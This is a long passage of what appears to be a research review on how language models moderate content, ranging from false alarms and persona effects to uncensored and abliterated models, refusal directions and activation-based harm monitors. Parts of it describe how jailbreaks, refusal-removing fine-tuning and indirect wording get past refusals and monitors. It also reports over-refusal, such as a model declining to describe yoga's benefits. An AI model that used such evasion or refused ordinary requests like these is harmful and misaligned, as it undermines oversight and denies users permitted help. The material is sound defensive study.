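A poorly fitting policy can also cause false alarms. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images. They judged all 1,000 posts from verified organisations, such as news media and universities, to be harmless. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3% of these 1,000 posts under its own policy and 4.5% when the prompt contained Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the chat model that Llama Guard 4 is based on, flagged 2.0% under Bluesky's policy.

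The guard also caught fewer harmful posts. Among posts that Bluesky had already moderated, it caught 61% of the harmful ones under Bluesky's policy, while Llama 4 Scout caught 96%. A second guard, Shieldstral, trained to follow whatever policy the user supplies, caught about as many as the Mistral chat model it came from, but it flagged 7.3% of the organisations' posts, compared with 1.6% for the chat model.

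These results reverse the pattern in Safety-Flag, where guards raised fewer false alarms than chat models. The difference is probably due to the test material. Most of Safety-Flag resembles the conversations that guards learn to label, while the Bluesky posts are public messages with images, which Majumdar and colleagues judged by a platform's own rules. A guard's low false alarm rate on chatbot conversations is therefore weak evidence that it will raise few false alarms on social media posts.

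The wording of the policy matters for chat models too. Adding detailed rules and exceptions to a bare list of labels roughly halved the share of random Bluesky posts that the models flagged. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 flagged none of the organisations' posts. If more precise rules remove part of a model's over-flagging, the model was probably applying a broader definition of harm where the policy left gaps.

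Recent general models and dedicated guards both do very well on clear cases. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) used 300 plainly harmless prompts and 1,100 plainly harmful ones, with nothing borderline. The best guard, Qwen3Guard 8B, caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts with no false alarms. The best general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the harmless ones. When judging answers instead of prompts, GPT-5.2 caught 95.4% of the harmful answers with no false alarms.

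These rates can't be compared with those on XSTest, because its harmless prompts are meant to look harmful. Waibl and colleagues also excluded responses without a verdict and counted a provider's blocks as "harmful" verdicts, so a chat model's refusals would not lower its detection rate. Their results still suggest that over-flagging by good current models happens mostly on borderline text.

### What the errors cost

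Harmless posts far outnumber harmful ones on most platforms, and a missed threat may do more damage than a wrongly removed joke. Hu combines these two considerations in a formula for the average cost of a moderator's mistakes:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

Here π is the share of items that are harmful, FA is the false alarm rate, Miss is the miss rate, and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. R is the loss per item, where one false alarm counts as 1.

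Suppose 5% of items are harmful. With λ = 1, OLMo's weighted error is 0.95 × 0.098 + 0.05 × 1 × 0.541 = 0.12. The table gives the results for three of the models and for a platform that flags nothing, which has FA = 0 and Miss = 1.

| Moderator | Cost per item, λ = 1 | Cost per item, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Flagging nothing | 0.05 | 0.50 |

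OLMo has the lowest weighted error of the three models when misses and false alarms count equally, even though it misses more than half of the harmful items. When a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, Qwen has the lowest weighted error. Llama does badly in both columns because nearly all of its weighted error comes from false alarms, whose weight does not change with λ.

Hu recommends OLMo when no more than 5% of content is harmful and a miss is about as bad as a false alarm, but a platform in that situation would do better to flag nothing. At 5% harmful content, Qwen becomes better than flagging nothing once a miss is about 3.9 times as bad as a false alarm. OLMo needs a ratio of about 4.1, and by then Qwen is already better than OLMo. So OLMo is never the best of these options, whatever the share of harmful content, as long as the error rates stay the same.

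Those error rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary posts, because several of the test sets include hard-to-judge harmless items by design. In the random sample of Bluesky posts, 2.7% were harmful, and Llama 4 Scout flagged 6.7% of all posts under Bluesky's policy, so its false alarm rate was at most about 7%. A platform that wants to use the formula should first measure both error rates on a sample of its own posts.

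### Offensive words, social groups and topics

Two earlier studies examined which features of a harmless text lead a model to flag it. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B Chat, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 on implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility without openly hateful words. They removed statements that contained profanity, balanced hateful and harmless items, and tried five forms of the question.

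Llama 2 and Mixtral over-flagged on two of the three collections, while GPT-3.5 was more balanced. For example, based on the precision and recall that Zhang and colleagues report, Llama 2 wrongly flagged 63% of the harmless statements in the Latent Hatred collection when it had to fill in "hateful" or "neutral", and about 33% when it had to answer yes or no and then explain.

They attribute the over-flagging to mentions of sensitive groups and topics. One of their examples is a news headline that reports vandals targeting the home of black women but expresses no hatred. The harmless statements in the third collection, ToxiGen, rarely combine a sensitive group with a sensitive topic, and the models seldom flagged them wrongly.

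This explanation is plausible, but the collections differ in other ways, and the researchers did not test it by changing the groups in otherwise identical sentences. Mixtral's results are also hard to explain by sensitivity alone. With the same multiple-choice question, Mixtral flagged every statement in Social Bias Frames, harmful or not, but on ToxiGen it raised no false alarms and missed 84% of the hateful statements. Over-flagging can still occur on ToxiGen, where Llama 3.1 8B flagged 94% of the harmless items in Safety-Flag.

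Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, examined the role of offensive words on a much larger scale. They took about 78,000 comments that human annotators had not labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. GPT-4o mini sorted the comments by whether they contained insults, slurs or profanity, and GPT-4o then answered whether each one was toxic. Its false alarm rates were:

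| Collection | With offensive words | Without offensive words |
|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 73% | 8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 36% | 7% |
| Civil Comments | 49% | 6% |

The false alarm rate was much higher for comments with offensive words. But about 42% of all false alarms were on comments without them, because such comments are far more common. A filter that corrected only for swear words would not fix those errors.

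Some of the false alarms may be correct, because the prompt asked GPT-4o about toxicity while the IsHate annotators marked hate speech. A crude insult can be toxic without being hate speech. Wang and colleagues regard the criteria of the three collections as similar enough to combine. But the gap between 73% on IsHate and 36% on Social Bias Frames, whose annotators marked offensiveness in general, suggests that the mismatch may matter.

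The false alarm rate also depends on the threshold. When GPT-4o rated toxicity from 1 to 5, its false alarm rate over all the comments was 25% if ratings of 3 and above counted as flags, but 6.5% if only 4 and 5 did. Many of the model's false alarms are therefore mild judgements that become flags when the question allows only yes or no.

To look for causes other than offensive words, the researchers turned to associations with topics and groups. They took short harmless comments without offensive words and asked GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B to imagine who might have written each one and in what situation. They then measured how much closer the imagined scene was to a given topic than the comment itself. For each topic, they compared this shift in two groups of comments:

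contrast = (shift on wrongly flagged comments) − (shift on correctly passed comments)

Politics, debate and conspiracy theories had the strongest contrasts. The contrasts for racial groups were much weaker and mostly close to zero. They would probably be stronger if mentions of race were the main cause of over-flagging. However, a scene that a model invents on request may have played no part in its verdict.

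The researchers therefore ran a more direct test by adding different introductions to 5,000 harmless comments. The neutral one was "In a discussion about something, someone commented". Others attributed the comment to a politician, a colleague, a Democrat or a Republican. The comment stayed the same, so any change in the verdict comes from the introduction.

The effects were small. Attributing a comment to a Republican roughly doubled GPT-3.5's false alarm rate, from 1.0% to 2.1%, and raised Llama's from 5.6% to 6.6% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 0.6% to 0.8%. Political context can evidently affect a verdict, but it explains few of the errors overall. The test had no introductions that mentioned race or gender, so it doesn't show whether those have a direct effect.

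Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both this study and Safety-Flag. It wrongly flagged 5.6% of ordinary comments with a neutral introduction when it gave a rating in this study, and 85% of harmless items when it chose a letter in Safety-Flag. The Safety-Flag items are harder, but a gap this large shows that a false alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing the texts and the question the model was given.

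### Testing harmlessness training as the cause

Wang and colleagues name safety fine-tuning and an uneven choice of topics in the pretraining data as possible causes of the associations they found, but they tested neither. Safety-Flag offers some evidence on the first. All its chat models were trained further after pretraining, but Llama mostly over-flagged while OLMo mostly missed harm, so such training is not enough to make a model over-flag. This agrees with the earlier result that the chat version of GPT-3.5 flagged fewer replies to hate speech than a version trained without human feedback.

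The opposite errors don't rule out an effect of harmlessness training. OLMo might have missed even more harm without it, and Llama might have over-flagged with or without it. The two models also differ in their pretraining data, their instruction training and their preference for one letter. Hu doesn't measure how much refusal training each received or how often they refuse ordinary requests.

The same method can also affect models differently. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) applied preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, to several models that had already learned to refuse harmful Arabic prompts. The models changed in opposite directions. Llama's refusals rose from 22% to 31% on harmless prompts and from 93% to 96% on harmful ones. In another version of the experiment, two Llama runs, labelled by whether harmless or harmful examples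 came first, refused 30% and 75% of the harmless prompts. Because the effects vary this much, comparing a single pair of models can't settle the question.

Comparing a base model with the finished chat model would also not be enough, because instruction training changes both the model's ability to follow a moderation prompt and its tendency to refuse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) followed several models through successive stages of training and found that base models almost never refused, while the instruction-trained versions refused reliably before any additional safety training.

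A better approach is to add refusals to a given model's training data. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) did this with three small models. Two of them then resisted more than 90% of harmful prompts, and the third more than 75%, but the refusal rate for harmless prompts that look toxic rose above 20%. The researchers' explanation is that training a model to refuse one prompt also changes its response to prompts that it represents in a similar way. Like the experiment by Xue and colleagues, this shows that refusal training can cause over-refusal, but not whether it also causes over-flagging. Testing that would require having the same models label texts.

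An experiment to isolate the cause would give several copies of one base model the same instruction training. Half of the copies would also learn to refuse harmful requests, and the other half would get the same amount of extra training on harmless material. All the copies would judge the same items, with a detailed policy and the answer letters in both orders. Studies that compare aligned models with uncensored ones come close to this design but have less control over other differences between the models.

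The pattern of errors would also indicate what the refusal training had changed. If false alarms rose and misses fell, while the models still ranked the items in much the same order of harmfulness, the training would have lowered the threshold for flagging, and a platform could correct this by raising it. If both kinds of error rose, the training would have damaged the models' ability to tell harmful text from harmless, and changing the threshold would not fix that. If the models refused more requests but labelled texts as accurately as before, over-flagging would need another explanation.

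## Aligned and uncensored models as hate speech detectors

If refusal training makes a chat model a worse moderator, one remedy is to use a model without it. Hobbyists and small companies publish "uncensored" versions of open models, made either by fine-tuning on examples that contain no refusals or by editing the weights so that the model stops refusing. In this comparison, an aligned model is one that keeps its developer's safety training.

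An uncensored moderator should refuse to classify posts less often, and refusals were the main problem with Llama 2 13B. It may also have a weaker built-in moral view. A platform that tolerates crude insults but forbids attacks on religious groups needs a model that applies those rules, and an aligned model might apply its developer's standards instead.

In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2025) tested whether uncensored models classify hate speech more objectively than aligned ones, and found that they were less accurate. In the August 2025 preprint, the aligned models reached 78.7% strict accuracy and the uncensored models 64.1%. In the version published at ACL, a computational linguistics conference (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026), the aligned figure is 69.0% and the uncensored figure is unchanged, which reduces the gap from 14.6 points to 4.9.

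Neither abstract gives a reason for the change. Only the aligned figure changed, so the cause is probably which aligned models were included or how they were scored. If the preprint excluded refusals and the final version counted them as errors, a refusal rate of about 12% would be enough to lower the figure from 78.7% to 69.0%, but there is no evidence that this happened.

Both versions are evidence against the idea that removing safety training produces a better detector, but they are much weaker evidence that safety training improves detection. Uncensored models can differ from aligned ones in family, size and other training, and the fine-tuning that removes refusals can also damage general ability. Selvaganapathy and Nasim seem to have become more cautious about this. In the preprint, they call safety alignment an "ideological anchor". In the published version, they prefer the term "censorship-as-deployed",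 meaning that they compared models as users find them and did not isolate the effect of alignment.

The 4.9-point gap is also no larger than the differences among ordinary chat models. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine instruction-tuned models label posts from the same five collections. When the prompt gave only the label's name, average accuracy ranged from 76.7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 83.3% for Qwen2.5 72B. Fasching and Lelkes, in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, likewise found that hate speech verdicts depend heavily on which of seven leading moderation systems a platform uses. Swapping one or two models in either group could therefore change the size of the gap, and perhaps which group scores higher.

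Both aligned and uncensored models misread irony, performed unevenly across the groups that the posts targeted, and were overconfident. Removing safety training evidently doesn't fix these problems.

### How far a persona shifts the verdicts

Selvaganapathy and Nasim also gave the models political personas by telling them to answer as a person with certain views. The aligned models tended to keep their classifications, while the uncensored ones followed the persona more readily.

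Resistance to personas protects a platform against manipulation. An employee with a partisan aim could add a persona to the moderator's prompt, or a user could hide one in a post, and a model that follows personas easily would then judge posts by that persona's politics. But the same resistance is a problem if it extends to the platform's instructions, because the model needs to apply the platform's policy even when its default judgment differs.

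In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025), Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues measured how much adopting a persona changes a model's judgments of posts. They had six open models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, using a short description of each person. The test places people on a left-right economic scale and an authoritarian-libertarian social scale. For each model, they picked 400 personas from the four extreme corners of the resulting grid and had the model judge the same posts while playing each one.

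The persona's politics had a small effect on flag rates for 10,000 general statements. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 31.5% of them when playing an authoritarian right-winger and 36.7% when playing a libertarian left-winger. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 28.9% and 31.3%. The largest difference was on memes, where the 32-billion-parameter vision version of Qwen2.5 flagged between 45.1% and 53.2%, depending on the persona's corner of the political compass.

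These shifts barely changed accuracy. Llama 70B was 78.9% accurate with the authoritarian right personas and 77.9% accurate with the libertarian left ones. But the miss rate fell from 26% to 17%, and the precision and recall that Civelli and colleagues report imply that the false alarm rate rose from about 20% to about 24%. The persona changed how readily the model flagged posts, and the drop in misses and the rise in false alarms nearly cancelled out in the accuracy figure. On 42% of the statements, at least one of the 400 personas led to a different label from the rest.

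Political hate speech produced much larger differences. The test used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. Human annotators had labelled all of them hateful, so any post a model did not flag was a miss. The table gives the share that each of three models flagged when given left-wing and right-wing personas.

| Target of the post | Llama 3.1 8B, left / right | Qwen2.5 32B, left / right | Llama 3.1 70B, left / right |
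|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% / 48% | 54% / 37% | 70% / 51% |
| Communists | 65% / 43% | 51% / 39% | 69% / 55% |
| Conservatives | 56% / 42% | 43% / 51% | 54% / 62% |
| Republicans | 51% / 41% | 45% / 51% | 56% / 68% |

With a left-wing persona, the smallest model flagged more content regardless of its target. The two larger models flagged more attacks on the persona's own side and fewer on the other side. A platform could correct the smallest model's shift by changing its threshold, but no single threshold would correct a bias that depends on the target.

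These results are close to worst cases, because the researchers chose personas that had pushed each model to the political extremes. An average persona would probably have a smaller effect. All six models were ordinary instruction-tuned ones, so the resistance that Selvaganapathy and Nasim found in aligned models can only be partial.

It is less clear that safety training causes the resistance. *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) tested small chat models on political tweets with four political personas in three languages. Gemma 3 4B gave "offensive" a probability above one half in 2,621 of 3,564 cases, and the bias persisted with a persona meant to downplay offensiveness. This could reflect a low tolerance for offensive language, as the researchers suggest, or a preference for one label token, like the preference for an answer letter that Hu found in Safety-Flag.

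*Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using original and uncensored versions of the same models. When the researchers trained the models further to give them personality traits, the uncensored versions acquired the traits no more reliably than the originals. This result doesn't contradict Selvaganapathy and Nasim, because acquiring a trait through training differs from judging posts under a prompted persona. But it suggests that removing safety training doesn't make a model easier to influence in every respect.

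### Whether a definition corrects a wrong label

Ignoring a persona would do a platform little harm if the model still followed the written policy. Policies differ a great deal. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), a summary by Casanova and colleagues of their work for general readers, gives the example of the message "you are awful at this". A gaming platform might want to flag it as toxic, but it is harmless under a hate speech policy because it doesn't attack a protected group.

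To find out how far a prompt can change a model's idea of toxicity, Casanova and colleagues first asked each of the nine models for a label without explaining what the label meant. They then tried again with more help, such as the collection's official definition, four labelled examples, or both. Their main measure is the rescue rate:

rescue rate = wrong first labels that the new prompt corrected / all wrong first labels

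The new prompt corrected 34.8% of the errors overall, ranging from 27.8% for Qwen2.5 72B to 44.2% for Mistral Small 24B. Larger models were not consistently easier to correct. When a model had stated more than 90% confidence in its wrong label, the new prompt corrected only 20.8% of the errors.

The researchers also tested prompts with a definition borrowed from another collection, and the 34.8% average may include them. The counts behind the average imply eight new prompts per error, but only five of the prompt types the researchers describe used the right definition or matching examples.

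Changing the prompt can also make correct classifications wrong. Average accuracy rose only from 80.3% with the bare label to 82.0% with the official definition. It would have risen more if the new prompts had corrected about a third of the errors without introducing others.

The models still took some account of definitions, flagging about 25 percentage points more posts with a broad definition of toxicity in gaming than with a hate speech definition limited to attacks on identity groups. The political personas changed flag rates on general statements by only 2 to 5 points. The two comparisons used different posts and mostly different models, but ordinary chat models seem to respond much more strongly to a definition than to a persona, which is what a platform would want.

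A definition can change how much a model flags without correcting its errors on particular posts. Stated confidence doesn't reveal the problem, because it averaged between 85% and 91% whether or not the definition fitted the collection.

Safety training is one possible reason why wrong labels persist, but Casanova and colleagues could not isolate its effect because all nine models were instruction-tuned. They also found persistent errors in two tasks that have little to do with harm, detecting irony and telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Labelled examples corrected 45% of the errors in those tasks. Refusal training should not make a model keep a wrong label for irony, so much of the persistence probably has other causes. Some posts are ambiguous, and some of the counted errors may be mistakes by the original annotators.

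A platform can check how closely a model's definition of toxicity matches its policy before labeling any posts. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then used text-similarity models to measure how close the explanation was to each collection's definition. Within a given collection, models with closer explanations tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 across 54 model-collection pairs. That correlation is too weak for the comparison to replace testing on real posts, but the comparison could help a platform choose which models to test. A platform can also train a separate guard model on contradictory policies, as CoPE's developers did, so that the guard has to rely on the policy in the prompt.

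### When a policy conflicts with the first verdict

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, test the model's judgement against the policy more directly. The eBay researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B 500 posts, of which annotators had labelled 150 hateful, 200 offensive and 150 neither. Each model first chose "remove" or "allow" without a policy in the prompt. They then added one of two policies. The permissive policy prohibits only explicit dehumanisation of protected groups, and the strict one prohibits any slur, derogatory language or offensive content.

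They measured how often the permissive policy turned a removal into an "allow", and how often the strict policy did the reverse:

override success rate = changed verdicts / first verdicts of the opposite kind

Llama's rates were 50.9% with the permissive policy and 48.0% with the strict one. Mistral's were 73.4% and 58.1%. Barreto and colleagues call the remainder "alignment inertia", the share of cases in which earlier training overrides the platform's instructions.

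These figures overstate the resistance, because the measure counts every unchanged verdict as a failure. Llama had initially allowed 127 posts, and annotators had labelled 99 of them neither hateful nor offensive. The strict policy does not require removing those 99, so a model that followed it perfectly would have changed at most 28 verdicts, a "success rate" of 22%. Llama changed about 61, so at least 33 of the posts it newly removed were among those 99.

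The same problem affects the researchers' most surprising result, that fine-tuning Llama on the strict policy made it harder to control. Its override rate fell from 48.0% to 21.3%. But after fine-tuning, it removed 75% of the hateful posts and 79% of the offensive posts that it had first allowed, and only 5% of the harmless ones. That is close to what the policy requires, so fine-tuning appears to have made Llama follow it more accurately.

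Under the permissive policy, Llama still removed 183 of the 373 posts it had originally removed. Up to 150 of these could be hateful posts that even the permissive policy would remove, depending on how many are explicitly dehumanising. Llama's resistance to the policy could therefore be anywhere from 9% to 49% of its original removals. To narrow this range, a researcher would have to count only the posts where the first verdict conflicts with the permissive policy.

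### A model and its own uncensored version

The aligned and uncensored groups differ in model family and size. Comparing a model with a copy that differs only in that it no longer refuses would avoid those differences. Abliteration comes close to producing such a copy by finding a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and editing the weights to remove it.

*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 30B with abliterated copies from a single publisher. Each model read the same analysts' briefs and predicted whether the price of a Polish share would rise or fall over the coming week, a task unrelated to harmful content. The original models never refused in 10,800 predictions, so abliteration had no refusals to remove.

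Abliterated Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and abliterated Qwen did so 7.4 points more often than its original. Stated confidence fell slightly in Gemma and rose in Qwen. Both abliterated models still followed the required answer format, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain these changes.

Short-term share prices are almost impossible to predict, so a change in outlook may have affected judgments of the briefs more than it would affect judgments of a plainly hateful post. Even so, the result complicates the case for uncensored moderators. If an abliterated model passes more posts than the original, it may have lost a moral view that interfered with the policy, or it may have become more likely to give favourable answers in general. Testing both versions on hate speech and on a neutral task, such as judging whether a review is positive,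 would help separate these explanations. A shift only in the hate speech labels would be better evidence that the model had lost a moral view.

Downloaded models can also differ in ways unrelated to their weights. Fafuła's first copy of abliterated Gemma came with an outdated version of the template file that formats prompts for the model, and this garbled the instructions. Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it with the original template. In a moderation study, the same fault could make an uncensored model look bad at following a policy when the policy text had been garbled.

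## Judging harm and refusing as separate signals inside a model

Abliteration stops a model from refusing by removing one direction from its activations. Researchers have used similar directions to test whether a chat model detects the harm in a request separately from whether it refuses. A model that answers a harmful request may have missed the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. If it detected the harm, a platform could still build a classifier from the model by reading something other than its reply.

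### Finding a direction

A language model processes text in layers, and its activations at each layer include a list of numbers for every token, usually several thousand. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to those numbers. Researchers usually find one by running the model on two sets of prompts, recording the activations at the same layer and token position, and subtracting the averages:

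direction = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Averaging cancels out much of what differs from prompt to prompt, such as the topic, and leaves what consistently separates the two sets. Steering means adding the direction to the activations, or subtracting it from them, while the model processes another prompt. If the model's behaviour changes, the direction affects that behaviour rather than merely correlating with it.

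In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they picked the one direction that best controlled refusal. Erasing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

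Later work found more than one such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified regions with up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. Any two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

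Steering along any of the 11 directions still had much the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together, and the choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusal. Turning refusal up or down this way reduces one kind of error and increases the other, without making the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Chat models refuse nearly all of the plainly harmful prompts in these sets and answer nearly all of the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could reflect the harm in the prompt, the coming refusal, or both. To separate them, a researcher needs harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses.

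### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used such mistakes to study Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request, which is the first point where the model has processed the whole request, with activations at the last token before the reply. The chat format adds a few fixed tokens between these two positions in every request to mark the start of the model's turn.

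They first observed that the models refused harmful requests less often when these fixed tokens were missing. Llama 3's refusal rate fell from 96% to 59%, Qwen2's from 98% to 81% and Llama 2's from 100% to 85%. This suggested that refusal forms only once the model reaches those tokens. But Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated the experiment on 18 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* and found that removing the tokens mostly made the replies incoherent. The models did not comply more often, so the drop in refusals is weak evidence about where refusal forms.

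The comparison of activations is more convincing. At each position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then measured which of these two averages the model's mistakes resembled more:

| Type of mistake | At the end of the request | Just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, answered | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
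| Harmless request, refused | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

The model's activations at the end of the request grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those just before the reply grouped mainly by whether the model was about to refuse.

Mishra and colleagues confirmed the separation on 15 models with a different test. They used prompts that one model refused and another answered. A score that depends only on the prompt will tend to be high or low for both models, so it can't match both models' behaviour. Their statistic is 0 for a score that all models share, and about 0.45 for a direct estimate of each model's own chance of refusing. It was 0.04 for the harm score at the end of the request and 0.23 for the same score just before the reply. The refusal signal is therefore weak at the end of the request, and most of it appears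 later.

### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harm direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction just before the reply. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, yet steering along either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. Llama 3 refused up to 94% of these requests when steered along the harm direction and up to 100% when steered along the refusal direction. Steering along the harm direction was much less effective in the other two models.

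Since both directions can cause refusals, counting refusals doesn't show what each one does. The researchers needed a task in which more harm and more refusal would lead to different answers. They added a question after each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical word of refusal. These are the results for Qwen2:

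| Request | Steering | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Towards harm | Changes from "No" to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | Away from harm | Changes from "Certainly" to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

Changing the harm signal reversed the model's verdict, while changing the refusal signal mostly left it correct. Results were similar for Llama 3, which was asked a slightly different question.

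Zhao and colleagues applied the harm direction only to the tokens before the question, but applied the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect when applied to the request alone. The contrast between the two interventions may therefore depend partly on which tokens they steered.

The refusal direction also affected some verdicts. When Zhao and colleagues steered the model away from refusal on harmless requests, it tended to answer "Certainly", a false alarm. A refusal signal may make "No" more likely, whatever "No" means in the prompt. If so, refusal training could cause misses when the question is "Is this harmful?" and false alarms when it is "Is this safe?". "No" meant harmless in all of Zhao and colleagues' questions. Asking the question both ways would test this explanation, much as Hu tested the preference for answer letters by swapping them.

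### Over-refusal and jailbreaks

If the two signals are separate, a model can refuse a request that it correctly judges to be harmless. In Llama 2, the harmless requests that the model refused had low harm scores. Llama 3 refused to explain the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company", probably because of the word "sever". This fits the finding by Xue and colleagues that refusal training can make a model associate harmless phrases with refusal. On such prompts, the harm signal would be a better basis for moderation than the refusal.

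The harm signal can react to words too. Mishra and colleagues tested a request for synonyms of "happy" that the writer could "murder" in an essay. Llama 3 8B answered it, but its harm score at the end of the request was high enough to raise a false alarm. Gemma 3 12B refused the same request, although its harm score stayed below the threshold.

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal but leave much of the harm signal in place, so the model answers a request that its activations still mark as harmful. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harm signal as well. A monitor that reads the harm signal could catch the first kind of jailbreak but would miss many of the persuasive prompts.

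In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar variety in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They also recorded activations while the models wrote their answers. The harm signal returned during the answer even when it had been low at the end of the prompt, although it was weaker for one type of attack. The model had already started to comply by then, but the signal's return is a reason to monitor answers as well as prompts.

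Chua and colleagues then trained the models so that harmful requests would raise the harm and refusal signals together. On average, jailbreaks succeeded less than a quarter as often as before, and the models refused fewer harmless requests. Training can therefore narrow the gap between detecting harm and refusing.

Training can also remove refusals while leaving the harm signal intact. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to answer new harmful requests, but their harm scores for these requests barely changed. An uncensored model may therefore still hold the information a moderator needs.

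That experiment removed refusals, but the main question about chat models is what happens when a developer adds them. Finished chat models have a harm signal, so refusal training doesn't have to erase it. A researcher would have to measure the signal in the same model before and after the training to find out whether it gets weaker or stronger.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harm signal into a monitor called Latent Guard. It needs about 100 harmful and 100 harmless example prompts, which it uses to compute an average activation for each group at every layer. A new prompt gets this score:

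harm score = average over layers of [cos(h, H) − cos(h, S)]

Here h is the activation at the last token of the request, H is the average activation for the harmful examples, S is the average for the harmless ones, and cos is cosine similarity. A positive score means the request is closer to the harmful examples, and Latent Guard flags it. The chat model computes h anyway, so the check needs no second model and finishes before the reply begins.

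The researchers compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, a dedicated guard model. Each column below uses prompts that one chat model had handled wrongly, so the test prompts differ between columns. Each cell gives the share of prompts that Latent Guard classified correctly, then the share for Llama Guard 3.

| Test prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with added nonsense text | 100% / 100% | 91% / 99% | 100% / 98% |
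| Jailbreaks with persuasion | 42% / 0% | 65% / 7% | 75% / 18% |
| Jailbreaks with a ready-made template | 100% / 76% | 100% / 50% | 54% / 91% |
| Other harmful requests, answered | 94% / 46% | 59% / 37% | 55% / 59% |
| Harmless requests, refused | 100% / 84% | 79% / 50% | 92% / 50% |

Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons. At least in the two Llama models, it succeeded on both harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that the model refused, which shows that it was not just copying the model's refusals.

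The test favours Latent Guard in some ways, though. Latent Guard's harmless examples came partly from XSTest, which also supplied the refused harmless requests in the test. Four of the five rows contain only harmful prompts, so a monitor can score higher on them just by flagging more.

Latent Guard did worse on ordinary conversations from ToxicChat. With Qwen2, it caught 34% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 20% of the safe ones, while Llama Guard 3 caught 47% and wrongly flagged 7%. With Llama 2, Latent Guard caught 73% but wrongly flagged 65%.

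Adding examples from the platform's own material may improve detection. On the hateful texts in an OpenAI moderation dataset, Latent Guard with Qwen2 caught 40% and Llama Guard 3 caught 75%. After Zhao and colleagues added a small number of examples from the same dataset, such as 50, Latent Guard caught 92%. They reported results only for the unsafe categories, so the false alarm rate may also have risen.

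Mishra and colleagues removed this uncertainty by comparing monitors at the same false alarm rate. They used 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, reworded so that the harmful ones looked more innocent and the harmless ones more suspicious. They set each monitor's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, which was 4.5% for the typical model. The table gives the median results across the 15 models.

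| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 23% |
| Simple word-based classifier | 24% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% |
| Latent Guard's score, read just before the reply | 44% |

In 13 of the 15 models, Latent Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the model itself refused, and it caught more in none of them. Many of the requests it missed were worded indirectly. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found that blunt wording also strongly affects a dedicated guard.

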